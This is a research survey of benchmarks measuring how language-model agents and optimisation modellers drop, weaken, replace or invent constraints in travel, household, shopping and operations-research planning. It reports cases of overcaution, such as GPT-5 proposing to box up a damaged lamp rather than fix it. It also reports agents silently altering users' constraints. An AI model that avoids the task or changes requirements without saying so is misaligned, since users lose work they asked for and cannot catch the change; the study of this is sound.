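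*Revealing the Barriers of Language Agents in Planning* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on 180 of the requests. The models received the travel information in advance, so poor searching couldn't cause a failure. OpenAI's o1, the strongest reasoning model of the time, passed 15.6%. The table breaks down the scores of two other models, in percent.

| Model and method | Commonsense, micro | Commonsense, macro | Hard, micro | Hard, macro | Final pass rate |
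|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7 | 31.1 | 53.6 | 31.1 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o with written reminders | 89.2 | 41.7 | 51.7 | 27.2 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o after fine-tuning | 95.3 | 68.9 | 62.6 | 39.4 | 25.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.8 | 18.9 | 33.1 | 16.1 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with written reminders | 84.9 | 23.9 | 39.5 | 24.4 | 6.1 |

These models are old and their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the breakdown is still useful. GPT-4o's 7.8% understates how often it followed the traveller's instructions, because it counts only plans that satisfied every stated and unstated constraint. Of its plans, 31.1% satisfied every stated constraint, and the same share satisfied every unstated one. If the two kinds of success were independent, 9.7% of plans would have satisfied both, which is not far from the actual figure.

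Fine-tuning (further training on examples, here 45 of them) helped much more with unstated commonsense rules than with the hard constraints stated in the request. GPT-4o's macro score rose by 38 points on commonsense and by 8 on hard constraints. The score of GPT-4o Mini, a smaller version, fell from 20.0% to 17.2% on hard constraints. Xie and colleagues' explanation is that a model can learn commonsense rules in training because they are the same for every trip, whereas it has to read the traveller's own constraints afresh in each request.

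### Did the agent use the price?

A plan can stay within budget because the agent compared prices, or because the hotel it happened to pick was cheap. Xie and colleagues tried to tell these apart. They took the items an agent had chosen, replaced attributes such as the price with an empty token in the prompt, and measured how much less likely the model became to make the same choice. In simplified form, the attribution score is

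P(choice | full prompt, plan so far) − P(choice | prompt with the attribute blanked, plan so far).

Suppose a model picks a certain hotel with probability 0.60 when it can see the price and 0.58 when it can't. The score is the difference, 0.02, so the price evidently had little effect on the choice. If the probability instead falls to 0.10 without the price, the score is 0.50, and the model was relying on the price.

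Every model scored below 25 for constraints, on a rescaled measure where 100 would mean that one part of the prompt dominated the plan. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, so the researchers could apply it only to open models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families. For Llama 3.1 70B on TravelPlanner, cuisine was the only attribute that contributed much. The request also had less influence as the plan got longer, so it affected the later days of a trip less than the first.

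In the same study's blocks puzzles, deleting the rules from the prompt cut Llama 3.1 70B's success rate from 38.8% to 9.8%, so that model was using them. The much weaker Qwen2-7B's rate rose from 2.4% to 3.6%.

I trust the ranking of attributes more than the low maximum score. A score of 25 out of 100 might be adequate for a constraint that shares its influence with the request, the list of hotels and the plan so far, and Xie and colleagues warn that the absolute value doesn't determine performance. Blanking a price is also an odd intervention, because the model can't infer from a missing price that the hotel is too expensive. Raising the price above the budget would be a better test, because only an agent that follows the constraint, rather than one that met it by luck, should then switch hotels.

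### Forty rules about a pickle jar

People often mention a constraint only when they see a plan that breaks it. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is built around this habit and uses 307 household tasks, such as opening a tight jar or getting the creases out of a shirt. Each task has two sets of constraints that the agent can't see at first. World constraints cover missing objects ("there is no iron at home"), and user constraints cover what the person dislikes, such as tools that give off a lot of heat.

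The researchers generated the constraints by blocking the obvious solutions. Three models proposed plans, and another model listed the tools in those plans as missing and their properties as disliked. The three models then planned around these constraints, and their new plans led to further constraints. Three rounds produced three tiers of difficulty, averaging about 21, 41 and 80 constraints per task. In the easiest version of the jar task, the home has no butter knife, large bowl or rubber mallet. In the hardest, 19 objects are missing, including the freezer and the kitchen sink. Each task comes from an older dataset and has a known solution, and the researchers removed any constraint that ruled it out.

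The agent proposes a plan, a judge model (GPT-5.4) looks for violations, and a simulated user points them out. If the plan breaks both kinds of constraint, the user mentions only the missing objects in that turn. The conversation ends when a plan satisfies every constraint, or when the agent only repeats earlier violations for two turns in a row.

Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest tier to the hardest. These are the results for the middle tier.

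| Model | Final plan met every constraint (%) | Plan also good enough to do the job (%) | Repeat violations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.6 | 67.8 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 85.3 | 61.9 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.2 | 43.3 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 67.8 | 42.4 | 1.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.0 | 35.5 | 1.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.2 | 34.5 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.7 | 29.3 | 0.65 |
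| Qwen3-32B | 80.1 | 17.9 | 0.80 |

The last column counts only violations of constraints the user had already mentioned, since an agent can't be expected to follow one it hasn't been told about. By that measure, the stronger models did quite well. GPT-5 encountered about 4.5 new constraints per turn over some six turns, so it had probably been told around 25 by the end of a typical task, and it averaged well under half a violation of these per task. Across the ten models in the study, 17.9% of tasks ended with the agent stuck.

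The gap between the first two columns is more surprising. Gemini 3.1 Pro met every constraint in 91% of tasks but produced a good plan in only 35%. When asked to fix a table lamp with damaged wiring, GPT-5 told the user to unplug the lamp, tie a plastic bag over the plug, write a warning on the bag, and put the lamp away in a box on a high shelf. This plan breaks no constraints but doesn't repair the lamp, just as an agent can satisfy every rule about deployment by never deploying. In another poor plan, Gemini 3.1 Pro suggested smoothing a wrinkled shirt by leaving it under a mattress for an hour.

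(The pass mark matters here. Judges scored each plan from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, and an average below 4 on any one of them meant failure. With a pass mark of 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rises to 69%.)

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the models were forgetting constraints by adding a list of all those mentioned so far to every prompt. The share of plans that met every constraint typically rose by 5 to 15 points, so forgetting had caused some of the violations. Accuracy rose by less than 3 points for three of the four models tested. In another experiment, the simulated user pointed out weaknesses in plans that already met the constraints, for example that a plan wouldn't work. Accuracy improved by around 10 points, but the share of plans that met every constraint fell by roughly 20 points for two proprietary models and 40 for two open ones. Because revisions can break constraints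 that a plan already met, it is probably worth checking them again after asking an agent for improvements.

### The most common error in a whole plan

AdaPlanBench doesn't measure how often agents violate constraints in more ordinary work, because real people don't have forty preferences about a task like opening a jar. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring this. Its 4,209 cases cover 22 fields, and some come from real traffic on a public agent platform. In 1,109 of the cases, the model has to write a complete plan, including every tool call, before acting. A judge model then marks the plan for six kinds of error, and one plan can contain several. The table gives the percentage of plans with each error.

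| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | Range over 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the goal | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.3–7.8 |
| Left out part of the task | 2.9 | 4.5 | 33.5 | 2.9–47.9 |
| Violated a constraint | 16.4 | 24.4 | 43.7 | 16.4–50.0 |
| Faulty logic or order | 6.3 | 11.4 | 36.4 | 6.3–45.1 |
| Misused a tool | 2.3 | 3.2 | 15.2 | 2.3–25.6 |
| Made something up | 3.8 | 5.3 | 9.3 | 2.7–32.8 |

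Violating a constraint was the most common error for every model but one of the twelve, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which more often left out part of the task. It also seems to be the error that persists most in better models. GPT-5 almost never misunderstood the goal and rarely left anything out, but about one in six of its plans still violated a constraint. It got 74.5% of the plans right, so if every violation made a plan wrong, nearly two thirds of its wrong plans contained one.

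Models broke fewer rules when they planned only the next one to three actions, with a record of what had happened so far. The rate was between 3.9% and 20.3%, and faulty logic became the most common error. The two sets of tasks differ, but the result makes sense because a budget or deadline depends on the whole plan, and a model can easily exceed it even if each step seems to respect it.

The category covers instructions from both the system's operator and the user, and it doesn't distinguish between constraints the model dropped, weakened or replaced.

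Sun and colleagues also found that a second model's criticism could repair many plans. InternVL3.5-241B, an open model, went from 22% correct to 60% when the critic used the six error types as a checklist, and to 43% without it. This seems to conflict with the AdaPlanBench experiment, where feedback led models to break constraints. The results may differ because this checklist includes constraint violations, while the AdaPlanBench feedback covered only the quality of the plan.

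In another 100 cases, the researchers made the constraints contradict each other, so the only right answer was to say the task was impossible. The models said so in 60% to 80% of cases. In the rest they went ahead, although any plan would break at least one constraint.

### When no car fits the description

Shoppers unknowingly ask for products that don't exist, because they don't know what is for sale. Kurmaz's AWARE-US benchmark consists of 122 requests for a car, each with a set of constraints that no car in the catalogue fully meets. In one example, the buyer wants a Chevrolet pickup with an automatic transmission and rear-wheel drive. The agent asks for details and learns that a price of at most 24,515 dollars is a "must-have", that the buyer strongly prefers a large truck, that 20 highway miles per gallon would be nice, and that running on flex-fuel is a bonus. When the search finds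 no match, the agent should drop the flex-fuel preference.

Kurmaz compared five ways of choosing what to give up:

- Greedy search drops whichever constraint leaves the fewest cars, as long as it leaves some.
- A solver-style method finds a set of constraints that conflict and makes a small repair.
- Local weighting rates the importance of each constraint as soon as the buyer answers the question about it.
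- Global weighting rates all of them together at the end of the conversation.
- Pairwise ranking compares the constraints two at a time.

The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gave up the constraint that mattered least to the buyer. The last column gives the share of requests for which the agent found a car without giving up any constraint, as a range across the three kinds of request. All figures are percentages.

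| Method | Four constraints, only one removal helps | Four constraints, any removal helps | Two constraints, either removal helps | Found a car without giving anything up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 43.9 | 12.5 | 48.8 | 20.0–36.6 |
| Solver-style | 14.6 | 10.0 | 22.0 | 4.9–22.0 |
| Local weighting | 46.3 | 55.0 | 63.4 | 0.0–22.0 |
| Global weighting | 65.9 | 40.0 | 65.9 | 7.3–14.6 |
| Pairwise ranking | 48.8 | 12.5 | 48.8 | 30.0–36.6 |

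When any of the four removals would help, a random choice would be right about a quarter of the time. The greedy and solver-style methods did worse. Both are good at finding a car but don't use the buyer's stated priorities.

The last column worries me more, because it shows how often the agent found a car without relaxing any constraint. No car in the catalogue satisfies any of these requests, so the agent must already have lost or altered a constraint while taking notes. This happened in up to 37% of requests with greedy search, and in up to 45% with Llama-3-8B and pairwise ranking. The agent never had to choose which constraint to relax, because the constraints in its version of the request didn't conflict. Kurmaz calls this silent underspecification. Checking the car against the agent's own notes would not reveal the error.

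It also explains the first column of figures. When only one removal helps, an agent with accurate notes could find it by trial and error, without knowing anything about the buyer. The greedy method still gave up the right constraint less than half the time, so its notes must often have been wrong. Training helped with local weighting. On a small test set, the share of cars found without giving anything up fell from 12% to zero, and the share of correct choices rose from 44% to 52%. With global weighting, training didn't reduce the silent losses. All three models in the study have only eight or nine billion parameters, and larger models may well take better notes.

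The benchmark asks the agent to drop a whole constraint, which is often more than the situation requires. If the cheapest suitable truck cost 24,900 dollars, a human salesperson would ask whether the buyer could spend 385 dollars over the limit. She would be openly weakening the price constraint instead of dropping it.

### Saying which rules are firm

The buyer's "must-have" and "nice-to-have" are hard and soft constraints, and a test can fail to distinguish them as easily as an agent can. In AdaPlanBench, the simulated user mentions missing objects before dislikes because Liu and colleagues consider the dislikes softer and more negotiable. But a plan that uses a tool the user finds unpleasant gets the same failing score as one that needs a tool the user doesn't own.

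*U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets users write each constraint in plain English and mark it as hard or soft. For a trip to Venice, a user might mark "children wear flotation devices in the water" as hard and "keep a relaxing pace" as soft. The researchers' earlier system, VeriPlan, had a slider for the strictness of each rule, but people couldn't tell what the numbers meant.

U-Define then checks the two kinds differently. A language model translates each hard constraint into LTL, and the system translates the result back into English so the user can reject a wrong translation. The planner writes three plans, and a model checker (a program that tests a formal description against logical rules) looks for violations of the hard constraints. Another language model rates each plan from one to five stars on the soft constraints and explains its rating. U-Define lists the plans with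 the fewest hard-constraint violations first and shows which rules each plan breaks. The user can then change the constraints or ask for another plan.

Lee and colleagues tested the system with everyday users, who planned a holiday, a wedding or a meal, and then with experts working in their own fields. When participants could set both kinds of constraint, they found the plans more useful and satisfying, thought the model performed better, and didn't find the system harder to use. They considered the hard rules especially important for a reliable plan. These opinions don't establish that the plans kept more of the constraints.

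The researchers also tested the translation on 36 hard constraints that participants had written. On average, the model's formulas were 83% similar to ones written by hand. This measure counts how many characters would have to change, so it is a poor guide to whether two formulas mean the same thing. One participant wanted the cook to get at least one snack during the cooking. The correct formula is F(cooking_active ∧ snack_given), but the model weakened the constraint by writing F(snack_given), which also allows a snack after the cooking is done.

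Most of the other errors were in the names of events. For instance, the model wrote "mom_external_battery_charger" where the reference had "mom_takes_battery_charger". A person would see these as the same event, but a model checker treats them as unrelated. If the wrong name stands for something that must happen before an outing, the checker will reject good plans because it never finds an event with that name. If the wrong name stands for the outing itself, the rule will never apply, and every plan will pass.

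### Should an agent keep to the exact words?

This report has so far counted every change to a constraint as an error, but travel agents might disagree. In *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine travel agents and eight travellers who had each tried planning a trip with Gemini and Tripadvisor in the summer of 2024. Constraints and preferences emerged and shifted as people looked at what was available. The travel agents expected this, and they asked about what clients hadn't said and helped them settle conflicts. The AI tools tended to produce an itinerary prematurely and to respond only to what the traveller had stated.

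These requests offer the best case for giving agents some latitude. An agent that follows a first request exactly may preserve details the user would have changed after five minutes of browsing. People also leave out what they think is obvious. Someone who asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon probably doesn't want a 19-hour stopover, and an agent that skips such flights has understood the request well. Under the definitions used here, that restriction isn't an invented constraint if the request implies it. But the agent decides what the request implies and can get this wrong, since a student with more time than money might gladly accept the stopover for a lower fare.

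The argument for exactness depends on the student's example. When an agent changes a constraint without saying so, it makes a decision that belonged to the user, who has no reason to suspect it. The pickup buyer may at least notice a price above the limit, but the student never sees the cheaper flight and will conclude that it doesn't exist. Users are therefore least likely to catch a mistake when latitude makes an agent more careful, which is also when latitude sounds most harmless.

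The agent can meet much of this objection by telling the user where it departed from the literal request. A one-line note such as "I left out flights with stopovers of more than eight hours; the cheapest of those would save you 90 euros" lets the student decide. That seems enough to me for a draft itinerary, which the user can change freely. The agent should ask before it pays for or cancels anything, because a note afterwards comes too late.

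An agent that confirmed every possible preference would frustrate users, and human travel agents are useful partly because they know which questions to skip. Current models, however, seem to ask too few questions. When Sun, Wang and colleagues removed information that a task needed, the twelve models in the Agent Planning Benchmark declined to go ahead in only 6% to 65% of cases (40% for GPT-5) and filled the gap themselves in the rest.

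An agent can disclose only the changes it has a record of. In the car searches that succeeded when they should have failed, nothing in the agent's notes showed that a constraint was missing, so even an honest agent would have had nothing to report. To catch such a loss, someone has to compare the notes with the original request. U-Define has the user do this by reading back each hard constraint before planning starts. That works for six rules about a holiday, but with forty, people may stop reading carefully well before the end.

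None of these benchmarks gives an agent credit for telling the user that it broke a constraint. In TravelPlanner, a plan that goes 20 euros over budget fails whether or not the agent says so, and AWARE-US checks which constraint the agent gave up but not whether it told the buyer. A score that separated disclosed changes from silent ones would fit users' needs better than either current score.

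## Optimisation models with missing, altered and added constraints

Added restrictions are easier to find in optimisation modelling than in travel or shopping requests. The language model writes out its constraints, and many test problems come with a set written by an expert, so researchers can compare the two and count omissions and additions separately.

The task comes from operations research, the field that uses mathematics to plan deliveries, staffing and production. The language model reads a business problem in English and writes decision variables (the quantities to choose), an objective (the quantity to maximise or minimise) and constraints. It also writes code that passes these to a solver, which finds the best values the constraints allow. The feasible region is the set of all combinations of values that satisfy every constraint, and it corresponds to a plan's permitted executions.

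### Precision and recall

Suppose a workshop earns 60 euros on each table and 20 on each chair. A table takes four hours to make and a chair takes two, and there are 40 working hours in the week. The workshop has promised a customer at least four tables, and it must make at least two chairs for every table. With t tables and c chairs, the problem is to maximise 60t + 20c subject to four constraints:

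- 4t + 2c ≤ 40
- t ≥ 4
- c ≥ 2t
- t and c are whole numbers

Only six plans satisfy all four constraints: four tables with 8, 9, 10, 11 or 12 chairs, and five tables with 10 chairs. The last plan is the best and earns 500 euros.

Suppose a language model writes five constraints: the limit on hours, the four promised tables, whole numbers, at least one chair per table, and at most eight chairs. Three of the five belong, so the model's constraint precision, the share of written constraints that belong, is 3/5, or 0.60. Its constraint recall, the share of required constraints that it wrote, is 3/4, or 0.75.

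Low recall suggests that the model dropped constraints and low precision that it invented some, but an altered constraint can lower both scores. For example, "at least one chair per table" weakens the two-chair rule, but it counts as one omission and one addition.

*Peering Inside the Black Box* (Refai and Ahmed, 2025) used these scores to evaluate GPT-5 and two small open models on four problems from the ComplexOR benchmark: packing a knapsack, assigning aircraft to routes, finding the cheapest adequate diet, and scheduling aircraft landings. Each model received each problem with six different prompts. The table shows the lowest and highest scores across the prompts, or a single score where all six were the same.

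| Problem | GPT-5, precision | GPT-5, recall | DeepSeek Math 7B, precision | DeepSeek Math 7B, recall | Llama 3.1 8B, precision | Llama 3.1 8B, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Aircraft assignment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 | 0.33–1.00 | 0.33–1.00 |
| Diet | 1.00 | 0.40–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80–1.00 | 0.71–1.00 | 0.80–1.00 |
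| Aircraft landing | 1.00 | 0.75–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50–1.00 | 0.75–1.00 | 0.50–1.00 |

GPT-5 never added a constraint in 24 runs, but it left something out in five, one on the diet problem and four on the landing problem. In all 24 runs, the optimisation model it wrote still led the solver to the correct optimal value, so a test of the answer alone would have passed every run.

The landing problem shows how this can happen. Each plane has a target time and incurs a penalty for landing early or late. Planes must also keep a minimum separation, the rule that GPT-5 only partly enforced. In the sample data, the three target times are 4, 8 and 14, and no pair of planes needs a separation of more than 4. Every plane can therefore land on time, so the lowest penalty is zero with or without the separation rule.

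Refai and Ahmed conclude that recall matters more than precision for getting the right answer. Many of the additions they describe were harmless, which helps to explain the result. They also report a correlation of 0.92 between numerical errors in the constraints and errors in the optimal value, but this seems to depend almost entirely on one run. In that run, a Llama model's answer missed the true optimum by 160 times its value, while no other reported error was larger than the optimum itself.

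### One word at a time

Three later studies describe individual mistakes in enough detail to classify them. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors into 83 types, 31 of them for constraints, and presents a detector built around the list. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a repair tool that uses 24 error types. *Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to check both the constraints and the solver's answer.

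| The problem requires | The model wrote | Class | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly two | At most two | Weakened | Li and colleagues |
| A whole number of items | Any number, fractions included | Weakened | Li and colleagues |
| A total of 500 | At least 500 | Weakened | Wu and colleagues |
| At least five large boxes | Nothing | Dropped | Wu and colleagues |
| In some cases, at least 10 chairs from supplier B | In those cases, at least 10 orders from B, or 100 chairs | Strengthened | Wu and colleagues |
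| 5B ≥ 2A | 5B ≤ 2A | Replaced | Wu and colleagues |
| Nothing about which units are running at the start | All units start switched off | Invented | Wu and colleagues |

A constraint can also disappear when the mathematical model is turned into code. In an example from Li and colleagues, the written model contains the constraint but the program never passes it to the solver, so someone who reviewed only the formulas would miss the error.

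Omitting one variable can loosen one constraint and tighten another. In the Opt-Verifier study's warehouse problem, a variable y is 1 if a warehouse is open and 0 if it is closed. The correct model limits each warehouse's supply to capacity × y, so a closed warehouse supplies nothing. It also requires each open warehouse to supply a minimum amount. Liu and colleagues describe a common mistake in which the language model leaves y out of both constraints. The first constraint is then too loose, because it allows closed warehouses to supply customers, and the second is too strict, because it requires closed warehouses to supply the minimum.

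### Wrong more often than missing

In *ORThought*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) sorted the errors in failed optimisation models into three kinds. An incorrect element is a necessary one that the language model included but wrote wrongly, a missing element is absent, and a spurious element should not be there. They compared three prompting methods, mainly using the small model GPT-4.1-nano. With every method, constraints were more error-prone than variables or the objective, and incorrect elements outnumbered both missing and spurious ones. Amonkar and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen3's scheduling programs.

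Yang and colleagues use "incorrect" for what this report calls weakened, strengthened and replaced constraints. They don't separate the three, though a user would experience them quite differently.

Wu and colleagues break the errors down further. Their tool checks that every requirement in the text has a counterpart in the optimisation model, and that every element of the optimisation model has support in the text. This resembles an equivalence check, except that a language model makes most of the judgements. They applied the tool to the output of eight systems, four of them general language models with various prompting methods and four smaller ones trained for this work. They also classified errors made by GPT-5.6 Sol. The table groups their 24 error types.

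| Type of error | Eight systems, 1,638 findings | GPT-5.6 Sol, 200 findings |
|---|---|---|
| Required constraint missing | 157 (9.6%) | 4 (2.0%) |
| Constraint without support in the text | 33 (2.0%) | 5 (2.5%) |
| Relation, limit or scope stated wrongly | 880 (53.7%) | 46 (23.0%) |
| Hard and soft requirements confused | 1 (0.1%) | 4 (2.0%) |
| Wrong variables, or wrong type or range | 78 (4.8%) | 5 (2.5%) |
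| Wrong objective | 240 (14.7%) | 28 (14.0%) |
| Wrong data or units | 10 (0.6%) | 11 (5.5%) |
| Error in the code or in reporting the result | 239 (14.6%) | 97 (48.5%) |

Across the eight systems, missing constraints were nearly five times as common as unsupported added ones, and misstatements were more than four times as common as the two combined. A few of the misstatements may concern the objective instead of a constraint. The specially trained models produced 115 of the 157 omissions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, omissions and additions were about equally rare, but those findings come from outputs that the tool failed to repair, so they aren't a fair sample of the model's mistakes.

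These are shares of findings, and one problem can produce several findings. The tool assigned the types itself, so an error it tends to miss will look rarer than it is.

In the Opt-Verifier study, Liu and colleagues put the proportion of missing-constraint errors at 37.3% on NL4Opt, a set of elementary problems, and at 20.0% on the harder Mamo ComplexLP. These figures seem to contradict the findings above, but the accompanying text describes the category as "missing or wrong constraints", so it may include the misstatements that the other two studies count separately.

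How a study classifies errors also affects whether constraints appear to be the weakest part of an optimisation model. Li and colleagues had experts label 6,292 outputs from 13 language models. The experts found errors in the variables of 1,126 outputs, the code of 675, the constraints of 571 and the objective of 92. Yang and colleagues found more errors in constraints than in variables. Classification may explain part of this difference. Li and colleagues count it as a variable error when a model allows fractions for a quantity that must be a whole number. The same mistake also weakens a constraint, because a requirement to make whole tables rules out plans that include a fraction of a table.

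All three breakdowns that count additions separately show few of them, although planning aids with more freedom to add steps may invent more.

### What the reference counts as required

Precision and recall can be misleading because the expert's list may be wrong, or a correct model may contain different items from those on the list.

Different constraints can define the same feasible region. The workshop's limit on hours could also be written as 2t + c ≤ 20. Adding c ≥ 8 would permit the same six plans, because four tables already require eight chairs, but it would lower the model's precision from 1.00 to 0.80. Llama 3.1 lost precision this way on the knapsack problem, where each item is either in (1) or out (0), by adding that the number can't be negative. DeepSeek Math lost recall on the diet problem for leaving out the same condition, which matters there because without it a diet could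 include a negative quantity of bread.

Li and colleagues don't count equivalent versions as errors, but someone has to recognise them, and a solver could do much of this. To test whether a model has kept "at least four tables", the solver would find the smallest number of tables that the model's constraints allow. If that number is below four, the plan is a counterexample. To test an extra constraint such as "at most eight chairs", the solver would search for a plan that the reference permits and the extra constraint forbids, such as five tables and 10 chairs. It would find no such plan for c ≥ 8, so this redundant constraint would not lower the score. This method applies the two-way comparison of permitted executions to numbers, and it works only if the two models' variables correspond.

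In one of Refai and Ahmed's runs on the aircraft assignment problem, the language model found two of the reference's four constraints, those on availability and demand, and added one that assignments can't be negative. They score this as a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 2/4. One of the missed constraints made each assignment a yes-or-no choice, written as "zero or one". The model had apparently written "zero or more" instead, so a single weakened constraint lowered both precision and recall. These scores also depend on the reference being right, which can't be checked by running the solver.

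This omission may not have been a mistake. The problem's text limits "the number of each aircraft allocated" to the number available, and the sample data include two aircraft of one type and three of another. The text does not forbid sending two aircraft of the same type on one route, but the reference does, so a language model that followed the text would lose marks. The other missed constraint concerned capacity, which Refai and Ahmed count separately in this example. But their full reference model has only three constraints, because the demand constraint already includes each aircraft's capacity. With three constraints, the recall is 2/3.

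Yang and colleagues reviewed three established benchmarks and found many outright errors. They corrected the expert annotations for 6 of the 18 problems in ComplexOR, the benchmark from which Refai and Ahmed took their four problems. They discarded 22 problems from NLP4LP and IndustryOR because the text didn't contain enough information to build a model, then corrected the annotations for 44 of 264 problems in NLP4LP and 23 of 83 in IndustryOR.

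Implied constraints are the hardest to score. For example, a maximum-flow problem might ask how much water a network of pipes can carry from one reservoir to another without stating that inflow must equal outflow at every reservoir in between. In the Opt-Verifier study, GPT-4o-mini left this rule out, but included it when the researchers had it identify the type of problem first. Hardly anyone would dispute that the problem implies the rule, so leaving it out counts as dropping a constraint.

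Wu and colleagues had specialists in operations research compare 339 outputs with the original problems. In nine cases, the text didn't settle whether the output matched the problem. Two of these problems involved quantities of staff or pills and didn't specify whether the answer had to be a whole number. Another required planes to land no earlier than their target times but also set a penalty for landing early, so the target could have been a hard constraint or a soft one. The specialists left all nine out of their main results. An ordinary benchmark has one reference answer, so it would have marked one of the readings wrong.

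### What the solver's answer reveals

Users often see only the solver's answer. The table shows what the workshop would get if a language model made one change to the original constraints.

| Change to the model | Class | Best plan | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Preserved | 5 tables, 10 chairs | €500 |
| No minimum number of tables | Dropped | 5 tables, 10 chairs | €500 |
| Fractions allowed | Weakened | 5 tables, 10 chairs | €500 |
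| At least one chair per table | Weakened | 6 tables, 8 chairs | €520 |
| No rule about chairs per table | Dropped | 10 tables, no chairs | €600 |
| At most two chairs per table | Replaced | 10 tables, no chairs | €600 |
| At least three chairs per table | Strengthened | 4 tables, 12 chairs | €480 |
| At most eight chairs | Invented | 4 tables, 8 chairs | €400 |
| At most seven chairs | Invented | None | – |

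Losing a constraint can't lower the maximum profit, and adding one can't raise it. Someone who knows that the true optimum is 500 euros can therefore get a clue to the error from any other figure. A user who doesn't know the optimum may be pleased with 600 euros until customers ask for chairs that the plan doesn't provide.

Dropping the minimum number of tables increases the number of permitted plans from 6 to 66 but leaves the answer unchanged. The mistake would affect the answer only if the data changed, for example if chairs became more profitable than tables. In Wu and colleagues' example, where the rule about large boxes was missing, the best plan happened to use six large boxes, one more than the rule required.

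Added constraints did clear harm in one of DeepSeek Math's attempts at the aircraft assignment problem. With one prompt, DeepSeek Math wrote the correct variables, the correct objective and every required constraint, but half of its constraints weren't in the reference, and its optimal value was off by 45%. Extra constraints can't lower the minimum cost, so the airline would have paid 45% too much for a valid plan.

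An infeasible result, where no plan satisfies all the constraints, is easier to notice because it needs no reference for comparison. For example, a workshop can't make four tables with two chairs each if it may make only seven chairs. But infeasibility doesn't prove there is an error, since some requests are impossible. In the example where a total of 500 became "at least 500", Wu and colleagues' reviewers still judged the model unfaithful, because infeasibility did not justify relaxing a stated requirement.

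It is uncertain how often an optimisation model that gives the correct answer contains errors. Wu and colleagues checked 359 outputs from DeepSeek V4 Flash that had the right answer and found errors in four (1.1%). Li and colleagues tested 13 language models and report rates of up to 31.1%. The gap is large, even allowing for the fact that 31.1% is their worst result and the two studies cover different language models. The studies may also differ in how strictly they define an error. For example, wrongly allowing fractional values often leaves the optimum unchanged, so a reviewer has to look for that error specifically.

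Code that runs without an error message is even weaker evidence. Yang and colleagues' system, which repairs programs that crash, got 25 of 31 failed programs running, but only 11 of these gave the right answer. The other 14 would have given the user a wrong plan without warning.

Liu and colleagues therefore have one language model explain the solver's answer in plain English and another check the explanation for absurd results. In the warehouse problem, the second model flagged a closed warehouse that was sending 90 units to a customer. On real modelling errors, this check found 79% of the faulty constraints and 94% of the faulty objectives. It suits missing constraints best, because they can produce odd answers such as ten tables and no chairs. It would probably miss the invented limit of eight, since four tables and eight chairs is a sensible answer. For a separate test of their checks,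 Liu and colleagues created 270 faulty models by deleting or rewriting variables and constraints. They didn't add any, so the high scores on that test don't show whether the checks can find an invented constraint.

Wu and colleagues' tool is better suited to finding an added constraint, because it checks whether the text supports everything in the optimisation model. GPT-5.6 Sol initially solved 51.2% of the problems they tested it on. When they only asked it to check and repair its own work, it corrected 7.9% of its wrong outputs but broke 6.6% of its right ones, so the total barely changed, to 51.7%. With the two-way comparison and strict limits on what each repair could alter, it solved 65.7% and broke none of its right outputs.

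## Parallel work made sequential and other restrictions nobody stated

A repair can lose a requirement that the first plan respected. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from cyber-physical systems, which are software-controlled machines such as trucks, cranes and drones. The mission required two trucks to drive to their destinations in parallel. A checking tool reported that they would collide, so the language model made them drive one after the other. The new plan was safe, and the tool accepted it because none of its conditions required the trucks to move at the same time.

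### From mission to movement

In the full version of the mission, each truck crosses a ten-metre square diagonally at one metre per second. Both trucks must arrive within 20 seconds and stay at least one metre apart. A robotic arm then unloads truck 1 and then truck 2. Dai and colleagues' system works out the movements in five steps.

1. The model writes a plan as a tree of tasks, in which each join means either "then" or "at the same time". It also writes formulas about the tasks, for example that the arm may start unloading truck 1 only once that truck has arrived. The formulas are in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL that can express time limits in seconds and conditions on measured quantities.
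2. A program looks for contradictions between the tree and the formulas. It rates each formula true, false or unknown, and sends only the false ones back to the model. The 20-second deadline is "unknown" at this point because the tree contains no durations.
3. The model fills in the details of each task, such as which truck moves and where to. It adds formulas about physical quantities, such as the distance between the trucks.
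4. A synthesis tool called SNIFF searches for movements that follow the tree and satisfy every formula.
5. If the search fails, the tool reports the problem and the tasks involved. The model returns to step 1, where it can rewrite both the tree and the formulas. It gets up to three rounds of planning.

In the worked example, the first plan had the arm unloading while the trucks were still on their way. This error showed up in step 2, and the model moved the unloading to after the drive. The trucks' direct routes still met in the centre of the square, where both would arrive after about seven seconds, so the plan failed step 4. The model's first detour avoided the collision but made truck 2's route 37 metres long, too far to meet the deadline. The second detour sent both trucks along the edges of the square. Each route was 20 metres long and the trucks stayed at least about seven metres apart,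 so this plan satisfied every part of the mission.

### Where "in parallel" went

Only a join in the tree recorded the requirement that the trucks run in parallel, and no formula repeated it. The model rewrites the tree after a failure, so when it made the trucks run one after another, it removed the only record of the requirement.

A formula for the requirement is easy to write:

F(begun₁ ∧ begun₂ ∧ ¬finished₁ ∧ ¬finished₂)

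This formula is true if, at some moment, both drives are in progress at once. A tree that puts one drive after the other makes the formula false, so step 2 would reject the plan. The system would also have to protect the formula during repairs, since a model that can rewrite the formulas can delete it.

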